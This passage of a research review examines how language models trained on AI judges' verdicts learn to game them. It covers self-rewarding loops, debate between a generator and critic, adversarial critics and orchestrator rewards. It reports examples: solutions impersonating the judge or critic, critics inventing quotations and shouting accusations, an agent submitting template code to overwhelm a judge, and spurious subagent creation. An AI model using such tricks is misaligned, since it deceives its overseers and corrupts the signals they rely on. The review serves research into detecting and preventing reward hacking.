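Many training schemes ask a model whether an answer is correct instead of using expert labels. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The reference answers served only for measurement. The model had to reply in a compact format without reasoning first, which held its accuracy to about 20 per cent.

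After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers to the test questions, up from 72 per cent. True accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent, leaving an over-reward gap of 0.74.

When one answer in five is correct, at least two in five questions will have all four answers wrong. Any preference pair from such a question contains two wrong answers, so the model can learn only which mistake the judge rates higher. In a control run, Zhou chose the preferred answers by comparing them with the reference. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap hardly changed, so the judge's verdicts, not DPO itself, caused the inflation.

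Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judge might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original judge, with its weights frozen, grade the wrong answers on a smaller set of 128 questions. It accepted 65 per cent of those written before training and 89 per cent of those written after the first round, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were tidy and on average shorter than before, and their errors were in the arithmetic.

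Zhou's explanation is that a shown answer anchors the judge, which then assesses how plausible the answer looks instead of working out the problem. The evidence comes from giving the same judge different instructions:

| Instruction to the judge | Share of wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|
| Say whether the shown answer is correct | 91% |
| Recompute the answer and reject if uncertain | 72% |
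| Write down an answer of your own, then compare | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

The two middle rows come from the 128-question set, and the others from the full test set of 1,319. A judge that worked independently would accept a wrong answer only when it had made the same mistake. This judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems, so working independently it should have accepted at most about 7 per cent of wrong answers. When told to recompute, it accepted ten times as many, so it can't have been working independently.

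Other judges had a similar weakness. Self-play raised the share of wrong answers that a Llama judge accepted from 48 to 57 per cent, and the share that a Gemma judge accepted from 76 to 92 per cent. Training against a panel of three model families, all of which had to approve, did not solve the problem. The panel accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 73 per cent afterwards, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with fixed judges, the policies' tricks also worked on a judge not used in training.

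When the training reward was the verdict of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Gaming therefore failed, but accuracy did not improve. The test also gave this remedy an unusual advantage, because the judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, while the same model solved only 20 per cent in the format imposed on the generator. The judge's own solutions could almost have served as an answer key. A generator and judge of similar ability would make more of the same mistakes.

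In a more realistic test on programming problems, Zhou had a judge choose its favourite from 16 programs and compared the judge's approval with the results of hidden tests. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first reduced the over-reward gap from 0.38 to 0.23. The same requirement widened the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

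The headline gap of 0.74 is also close to the worst case. A judge can accept at most 100 per cent of answers, so the gap can't exceed one minus the accuracy. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, their accuracy was between 76 and 88 per cent, and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

### From self-rewarding models to self-judging teams

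The scheme that Zhou tested goes back to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024). They had Llama 2 70B write answers, score them and train on its own preferences for three rounds, and found that it got better at both following instructions and scoring. This training improves the judging only as a side effect, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that reward hacking results when a judge stops improving.

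*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, in which the model judged its own judgements and trained on the better ones. The table shows how often each system's judgements agreed with people's, with ties included.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Both peaked in the second round. The meta-rewarding model's answers still improved on a conversation benchmark in the third round, from 8.20 to 8.34, before slipping to 8.29 in the fourth. Better answers therefore don't guarantee that the judge behind them is still improving.

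Later systems also write their own questions. In *R-Zero* (2025), a challenger earns reward for questions that make a solver give inconsistent answers. The solver then trains on those questions, using its own most common answer as the label. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 6.49 points higher on mathematics benchmarks. The news site VentureBeat reported that the share of correct labels, as measured against a stronger model, fell from 79 to 63 per cent over the same rounds.

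The challenger was writing harder questions each time, so this decline doesn't prove that the solver was getting worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled selected problems from an unlabelled collection, and its labels grew steadily more accurate over three rounds, even as it moved on to harder problems.

Majority voting is a natural choice when the question-writer and solver share weights. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) notes that there is then no reason to trust the question-writer's answer over the solver's. With voting, the paper's model scored 94.8 and 60.0 per cent on two test sets, compared with 82.6 and 55.3 per cent for a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

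A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) helps explain both the gains and their limit. If the reward goes to the most common answer, training makes the model give that answer every time. A model that gets a question right 55 per cent of the time will end up always right, but one that gives a particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time and the right answer 40 per cent of the time will end up always wrong. The reward reaches its maximum in both cases, and the failure doesn't require any agent to deceive another. The proof assumes that the vote picks the model's likeliest answer, which a small sample may not do.

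*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with a judge so that the system could also handle questions without a single short answer. One 3-billion-parameter model serves as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores the questions and answers, but it is rewarded only for writing its scores in the right format. Even so, average accuracy on 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 58.5 per cent when the system started from 16 questions written by the model, and to 59.9 per cent when it started from 967 real questions without answers.

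Without training for the judge's role, the second figure fell to 57.2 per cent. This is weak evidence that a judge should learn with the team, because the three roles share weights and the judge still changed whenever the proposer or solver trained. Removing the format rewards, the only rewards the judge receives, lowered the average by only 0.4 points. Format rewards also do not train the judge to be more accurate.

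### Separating a better judge from a drifting one

Running the same training twice, once with the judge frozen and once with it still learning, is the most direct way to find out whether learning removes the judge's flaws or adds new ones. Several researchers have done this on tasks with no answer key, and their results differ.

The most favourable evidence for training on a learned verdict comes from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge with separate weights scores the answers. The judge trains on pairs of answers that the researchers rank by how they were produced, not by the judge's own scores. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other, which borrows an idea from iterated amplification, an answer assembled from solved subtasks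 ranks above one the solver produced in a single attempt.

The full system, in which the judge keeps learning, improved throughout ten rounds. With a frozen judge, it did about as well for three rounds and then levelled off, ending 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The 1.7-point difference is more trustworthy, because models grade the open-ended benchmarks and may share the judge's preferences. Performance with the frozen judge levelled off but did not collapse, so updating the judge seems to have helped mainly by letting it distinguish good answers from slightly better ones, not by closing an exploit.

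Chu and colleagues also checked their rankings against a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It agreed with 88 per cent of the solver-over-challenger pairs at first and about 66 per cent later. It agreed with only 21 per cent of the subtask pairs in the first round, so most of those early labels were wrong, but agreement later rose to 70 to 80 per cent. The judge also had some human influence, since it started as an existing reward model trained on preferences that people had helped to curate.

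If the solver has learned a trick that the challenger lacks, pairs that rank the solver's answer higher could still train the judge to favor that trick. The subtask pairs may counteract this, because they rank the solver's ordinary answer lower.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found little difference between a frozen judge and one that changed with the generator. They asked the judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from about 30 per cent correct to over 90 per cent, nearly as fast as it did with the true answers.

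When training continued far beyond that point with the changing judge, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the collapse. The comparison between frozen and changing judges covered only the shorter runs, so it doesn't show whether either judge would have delayed the collapse.

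Zhou used the same questions and saw no early gain. This is probably because Zhou's generator couldn't reason before answering and had few ways to earn more reward except persuasion, whereas the generator here could first earn more by solving more problems. If so, gaming takes over once the generator can no longer improve by solving more problems, and a short experiment could easily miss it.

A few known answers were enough to stabilise training. Accuracy held steady when the judge was given the correct answer for 10 per cent of prompts, and fell only slightly at 1 per cent. The logarithmic reward may help to explain why so few are enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the reward by about 0.1, but if the judge has the correct answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001 for a wrong one, the reward is −6.9. One wrong answer caught this way can cancel the gains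 from about 70 wrong answers that the judge accepts.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best isolates drift. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers, using its own verdicts as labels and GPT-5 as the measure of truth. In the first round, they deliberately flipped some of the labels and trained two copies of the model on the same faulty set, so both copies began the second round in the same state. From then on, one copy judged its own answers using its current version, while the original model judged the other copy's answers. Both copies kept training on fresh answers, with no further labels flipped.

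| Share of first-round labels that agreed with GPT-5 | Change in safe answers after round 1, current judge | Change after round 1, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 points | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

Faulty labels harmed both copies in the first round, but with a frozen judge there was little further damage. When the current model was the judge, training on bad answers also damaged its judgement, so it produced worse labels for the next round.

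The same loop can also make a model safer when no labels are flipped. The model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8 per cent of the time at the start and 91.1 per cent after three rounds, while its share of safe answers rose from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, started with 71.8 per cent agreement, and its share of safe answers fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent in three rounds, even though none of its labels were flipped.

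Zhu and colleagues then tried to weaken the link between answering and judging. They identified which weight changes would alter the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and halved that part of each update. The smaller model then finished with 84.4 per cent safe answers instead of 45.4, which is strong evidence that the shared weights caused much of the decline. But the flipped labels were random, whereas a generator that games its judge exploits particular errors. Freezing the judge stops the drift measured here, but the generator could then keep exploiting those errors for the whole run.

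## Experiments with a critic paid to find fault

Another way to deal with a fixed judge's blind spots is to train a second model to point out mistakes the judge would miss. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of training in 2018 and called it debate. Two models compete to convince a judge, which may be weaker than either of them. They hoped that a judge that can't find a mistake alone could recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. However, the critic's reward also comes from the judge, so training can reward the critic for misleading the judge too.

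### The generator, the critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with this design. The generator, called Alice, writes a solution to a mathematics problem of the kind set in American school competitions. The critic, called Bob, writes a critique of the solution. The judge then reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

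The judge votes eight times on each exchange. If a fraction r of the votes goes to Alice, she receives a reward of r and Bob receives 1 − r. For example, if Alice gets six of the eight votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Neither reward depends on the known answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

Alice and Bob are the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, given different instructions. The model reasons privately before writing, and each training step updates it on both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

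The researchers also trained Alice without Bob, and in a third condition they replaced the judge with the true answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers:

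(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 ≈ 0.45

That percentage is less precise than it looks because the researchers did only one run with the true answers, compared with three without Bob and four with Bob. The lower bound of their estimate for that one run is 75.85 per cent. If that were the real peak, the same two points would make up about 66 per cent of the gap.

The difference after the peak matters more, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. With Bob, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held steady for much longer. A developer who trained too long would lose much less accuracy.

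Debate was slower, partly because half of each batch trained Bob and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They also matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40 per cent. The two showed no clear sign of the endless cycling that simple game theory predicts for some solver–checker pairs.

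### What Alice learned without a critic

In the runs without Bob, Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions after 30 per cent of the training, and in almost all of them after 60 per cent. Alice also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a pile, one at a time, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, followed by whichever of the first seven letters remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the boss could deliver letter 9 later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If k of the first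 seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

Alice claimed in the solution that Bob couldn't find any flaws and that the judge would find the reasoning easy to follow. Alice also called the problem an "Easy win" and several times broke off mid-sentence while writing about being rewarded. The judge accepted the answer of 128.

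The judge did not change during training, and it was instructed to ignore persuasive language. But as Alice's solutions changed, the judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A trick that fools the judge can work on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some, which may explain why impersonation spread so widely. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the skills Alice learned from the true answers transferred much less well to new problems, but its ability to win the judge's approval declined much less. They warn that even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour everywhere.

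With Bob in the exchange, Alice's late solutions no longer showed this pattern, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Part of the reason may be that an invented endorsement from Bob is much less believable when a real critique follows the solution. In the runs without Bob, Alice's instructions still mentioned an opponent called Bob, while the judge's instructions noted that Bob was absent from the transcript, so Alice was free to make up Bob's opinion.

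Some of Bob's critiques were also useful. Late in training, for example, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression involving three positive numbers. Alice derived a condition the numbers must satisfy, used the most extreme case it allowed, and got about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, Bob pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that extreme case. The judge checked the objection and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97.

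### How the critic learned to game the judge

Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even though its default instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. In another version, Bob's instructions were to present the strongest evidence against Alice. In both versions, Bob ended up mixing genuine objections with nitpicking.

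If a correct solution wins all eight votes, Bob gets no reward for honestly conceding. Complaining that the problem doesn't specify real or complex numbers rarely won him a majority, but even one vote gives him a reward of 0.125. Training reinforces the complaint because it earns more reward than conceding.

The reward could also override bad instructions. In separate runs, the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Alice obeyed at first, though it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. After more training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. An agent's instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior after long training on a reward that conflicts with them.

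These results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to a post by Kenton and colleagues about the research. Even with a 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the exchange.

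Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrain the players. Bob has an advantage because it writes second and can adapt its critique to the solution, while Alice has to prepare for any possible attack. The word limit is a crude restraint because it also prevents Bob from fully explaining a subtle mistake. It doesn't apply to Bob's private reasoning, so Bob can still search for a mistake at length.

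The researchers don't require Bob to be honest, since they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth. Allowing dishonesty is reasonable if the critic exists only to train the generator. But a coding team that kept Bob as its reviewer would have a critic that rarely approves correct programs, and a refiner that acted on Bob's objections could break working code. Debate also relies on both players trying to win, since two models that cooperated could mislead the judge together.

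### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues tested a judge that depended more heavily on the debate. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself.

On its own, Alice gamed this judge faster, with comments such as "The judge is convinced". Bob mostly bluffed when it took part. It invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and wrote its accusations in capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. Almost all of Bob's valid objections were about mistakes in copying something from one line to the next.

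The researchers added a third turn in which Alice could answer the critique. With the weakened judge, both the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy held up best when Alice could reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst without Bob. The reply raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and a critique. With the standard judge, a reply gave no further advantage.

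A reply may help because it can direct the judge back to the solution, where a false quotation is easy to check. In one exchange, Bob vaguely urged the judge to examine how Alice had calculated a derivative. Alice answered that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge upheld the solution. Adding Alice's reply as a third turn improved the verdicts but didn't make the arguments more honest, and Alice learned to use capitals and accusations in its replies.

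### Why other debate experiments went differently

Another group trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. Its generator became more accurate, but its critic exploited the judge more and more as training continued. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried a more elaborate form of debate and found that neither player learned much. The three experiments differed in several ways:

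| | Kenton and colleagues | The other mathematics experiment | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hard competition problems | Easier competition problems, largely mastered at the start | Questions about long texts |
| Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Source of the verdict | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model | Larger models that checked small claims |
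| Space for each critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | No critic, only probabilities |
| Accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose | No clear improvement |

In the other mathematics experiment, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic repeatedly used harsh, emotional language to declare solutions inadequate. In a version with four turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer answer.

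The generator improved even as its judge became less reliable, because a generator can improve as long as correct solutions receive a higher reward than wrong ones. In the invented cases below, 80 per cent of the solutions are correct.

| Stage | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Advantage of being correct | Judge's verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 76% |
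| Critic has become persuasive | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 50% |
| Critic wins almost always | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 21% |

In the second row, the judge does no better than chance, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one. In the third row, the generator has nothing left to learn from. This could be why Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the other experiment suffered from saturation, meaning that the model could already solve most of the problems when training began. They think this is why the researchers weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the later gain in accuracy could therefore have come from the model learning to fit its solutions within that limit.

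Saturation would also affect the critic. If the generator is right 95 per cent of the time, only one solution in 20 has a wrong answer to expose, and on the rest the critic can earn reward only by raising doubts about a correct answer. If the generator is right 70 per cent of the time, there are six times as many wrong answers to find. An easy problem set could therefore train a critic mainly to bluff. The longer critiques and the critic's final turn probably made this worse, but no experiment has varied these factors separately.

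The two results conflict less than they appear to. In both experiments the critic learned to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited this, and their main finding is that it did less damage than gaming by a generator with no opponent. In the other experiment, the generator kept improving even without a critic, so debate had less harm to prevent. That experiment also relied mainly on one random seed.

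Guan and Hou tested a protocol meant to solve a different problem. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible parts that nobody can find the flaw. The protocol has two players, a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks the smaller claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and divides that one further.
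4. The process ends with a claim simple enough for an outside checker to verify.

In theory, an honest prover gains on average and a dishonest one loses if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. The estimator was therefore trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). A probability of 0.9 for a true claim scores 0.01, while an estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

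The estimator's scores fluctuated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 0.5 each time.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Their measurements don't support this, because the prover hardly changed and so can't have learned to exploit anything. They also argue that the failure was structural and not a matter of scale, but their main run used a model with 1 billion parameters and lasted at most 100 rounds, with a prover update only every fifth round. Runs with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed, though the largest lasted only 120 rounds.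 The experiment shows that a sound incentive can be too hard for small models to learn from, but it provides little evidence either way about gaming.

### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues replaced Bob with an off-the-shelf model that they did not train further. Alice did no better than without a critic, and sometimes did worse. The same happened when they allowed debates to end in a draw. They conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice, but they give no figures for these runs.

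Two simpler changes that didn't give the judge an opponent's view of the solution also failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and rewarded the better one, Alice gamed the judge faster than before. When Alice had to divide each solution into short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

A 2026 study by Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, suggests the opposite about fixed critics. The researchers used best-of-n sampling instead of training weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then calculated what would happen if each player kept the best of several attempts, as scored by a weaker judge.

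Without a critic, selecting solutions to programming problems more strictly raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the decline in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference, and neither did selecting the best reply. Adding a reply helped with programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

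The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to one question, so the generator never develops a habit that gets past the same critic on thousands of questions. In a long training run, the generator can learn which mistakes a fixed critic overlooks. A fixed critic might therefore be enough under light optimization but fail as optimization continues. The main results also cover only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

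In one published example, a critique persuaded the judge with a miscalculated counterexample. The program under review used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point in a network. One critique tried several small cases, found no counterexample and still insisted that the formula must be wrong. The judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. Another critique considered a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a line. It claimed that the right answer was 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula is wrong, but the right answer is 5.

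### When a critique helps an untrained judge

A judge can use a critique well only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of untrained models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote the answer and the critique, and the weaker model judged. Unlike Bob, the critic was free to agree with the answer. For comparison, a judge read only the generator's defence of its own answer.

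The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by about 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. With a simpler prompt, one of these gains fell to 7 points. Most of the benefit came from accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters because accepting them trains a generator to make mistakes. The other two pairs showed no clear effect.

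In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and adding it made the judge much less likely to check anything. The judge instead treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. A second round of arguments made no measurable difference in any pair, so one critique provided most of the benefit.

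With five pairs, these conditions are hard to separate from general ability, since the successful pairs were also the most capable. A later rewrite, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

Human judges may respond to debate differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had both judge debates about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding a critic is therefore not a safe default, even before training rewards the critic for exploiting the judge.

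### Making the critic prove its point

*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, rewards the critic for finding real faults in the generator's output. The critic names one likely fault, such as a factual error in a passage or an input that a program handles badly, and a validator outside the pair checks the claim. If the fault is real, the critic wins and the generator loses; otherwise, the generator wins. Both agents continue to train.

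The method made generated text more factual and code correct more often. It outperformed both training on a learned reward model and checking outputs against a full list of requirements, which takes many more checks. A critic that kept learning was also more useful than a fixed one, which agrees with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary result.

The next table compares the critic's reward under debate and under this rule, assuming that the validator makes no mistakes and that a debate judge gives the critic six of eight votes for a real fault and two for an invented one. The generator receives one minus the critic's reward.

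| Program and critique | Critic's reward in debate | Critic's reward with a validator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program, real fault named | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correct program, fault invented | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong program, fault invented | 0.25 | 0 |

In debate, the critic can raise its reward by finding more faults or by making invented ones sound more convincing. With a reliable validator, only finding more faults works. Word limits and warnings about persuasive language then matter less, because the critic's style doesn't affect whether a program fails on a particular input.

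As the last row shows, the generator gets the full reward for a wrong program whenever the critic names the wrong fault, so the generator can gain by making mistakes that the critic tends to miss. Training the critic works against this, because the critic gets more reward as it learns to find those mistakes.

The validator also has to be able to settle the claim. It can run a program on the input the critic names if it knows the correct output. It is much harder to check an objection that an essay's argument is weak or that a research plan overlooks something important. If the validator for such claims is another language model, the critic can learn to persuade it, just as Bob learned to persuade the judge. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by training their verifier on known answers, and *RLAC* needs an equally trustworthy check for each fault the critic names.

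## Case reports and teams that game a reviewer without further training

Developers sometimes describe tricks that appeared in their own training runs, with no experiment designed to produce them. Other researchers have put already trained models into teams and observed how they respond to reviewers, without training them further.

### An agent that answered in code

Researchers at Meta found one such trick while building *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with tasks set in a simulated phone that has apps for email, chats, contacts and a calendar. An automatic verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a solution that human annotators prepared. A program checks the details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text, such as the content of a message.

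The researchers also used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In search tasks, the agent can look up anything before sending the user a single message with the answer, so its reward depended almost entirely on how the language model judged that message. One task was to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The agent wrote "Here's what I found", followed by a long string of template code full of nested conditions. The judge accepted the message even though it named nobody.

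The code in such messages grew more complex as the agent learned, and Froger and colleagues think this complexity overwhelmed the judge. Unlike the persuasive solutions in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, the messages contained no arguments in their own favor. Froger and colleagues then added a check on writing style that was the same for every task, and report that it stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking.

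This case shows that an agent can learn to fool a model judge during ordinary development. We can't tell how common the problem is, because Froger and colleagues don't report how many messages contained the code or how many runs produced it. They also don't say how long they trained after the fix. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies found a new trick within 20 steps of losing the old one, so a short follow-up would be weak evidence that the fix had worked.

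The exact checks made the verifier much more reliable on ordinary attempts. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, 99 per cent of those it accepted were correct, compared with 53 per cent for a language model that judged everything by itself. But the attempts came from various models running the benchmark. Unless some of those models had trained against the verifier, the test provides little evidence of how reliably it judges answers that training has shaped to fool it.

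### Critics in developers' own training runs

The *Gaia2* agent worked alone and its judge stayed fixed, but some developers use critics that learn. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares pairs of its own answers on tasks such as creative writing, and the preferred answers earn more reward. Its critic keeps training on the model's latest answers to tasks with checkable results. This helps the critic judge writing only indirectly, because a critic that gets better at marking mathematics may still overrate a certain kind of essay.

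A summary by the cloud company DigitalOcean lists some of the critic's marking rules, including bans on opening with praise and on justifying the answer's own quality. Both habits could raise a critic's score without improving the answer. Rentschler and Roberts's model developed the second habit, filling its solutions with assurances that they were correct. However, a written rule can only cover tricks that developers already know about.

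The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an older approach, in which the model judged answers to open-ended questions several times and the majority verdict became feedback for its own training. Using six votes raised its score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6. Like the sampled verdicts in *RL Tango*, voting doesn't remove a consistent bias. DeepSeek later trained a second checker to review its verifier's criticisms, in DeepSeekMath-V2.

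*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains one model both to write research reports and to evaluate them. As evaluator, the model chooses the marking criteria and earns reward when they lead to stable, reproducible behaviour from the writer. Stability is easier to measure than quality, but reports can be consistent without being good. For example, a criterion that rewards neat headings could produce very consistent reports that all contain the same factual errors. Both roles would earn more reward from criteria that are easy to meet, so the writer wouldn't need to deceive the evaluator.

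Outsiders usually can't check for problems like these. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that developers who release a research agent typically publish the model and its training data, but not a runnable version of the reward. Without it, nobody else can test which bad answers score well. A technical report that doesn't mention gaming is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

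### Training the orchestrator and freezing the subagents

Moonshot avoided one source of gaming in a later model by freezing the subagents while training the orchestrator, a model that divides a task among subagents working in parallel. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the developers did this to avoid unstable training and the problem of credit assignment.

Frozen subagents can't learn to please the orchestrator. The orchestrator can still game its own reward, which has three parts:

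reward = λ₁ × (bonus for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The developers added the first bonus because an orchestrator may otherwise do everything with a single agent. But the bonus also encourages what they call spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the work usefully. They identify this as reward hacking and added the second bonus to discourage it.

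An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks. The developers limit this in two further ways. They reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counts. They also cap the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose a task needs 30 steps of work. If the orchestrator spends one step dividing it evenly among three subagents, the total is 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. If it gives all the work to one subagent and creates nine others with nothing useful to do, the total is 31.

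The finished system scored 79.0 per cent on a measure of accuracy and completeness in broad searches, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single agent, and took as little as a quarter of the time. The developers' account of the reward has no figures for how often spurious parallelism occurred or how much each countermeasure reduced it.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other public industrial system whose developer disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, and judged that Moonshot had published too little for others to reproduce its work. The best-documented commercial case therefore provides no evidence about subagents trained on a supervisor's verdicts, though it does show that one developer considered joint training troublesome enough to avoid.

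### When an author and its judge share a conversation

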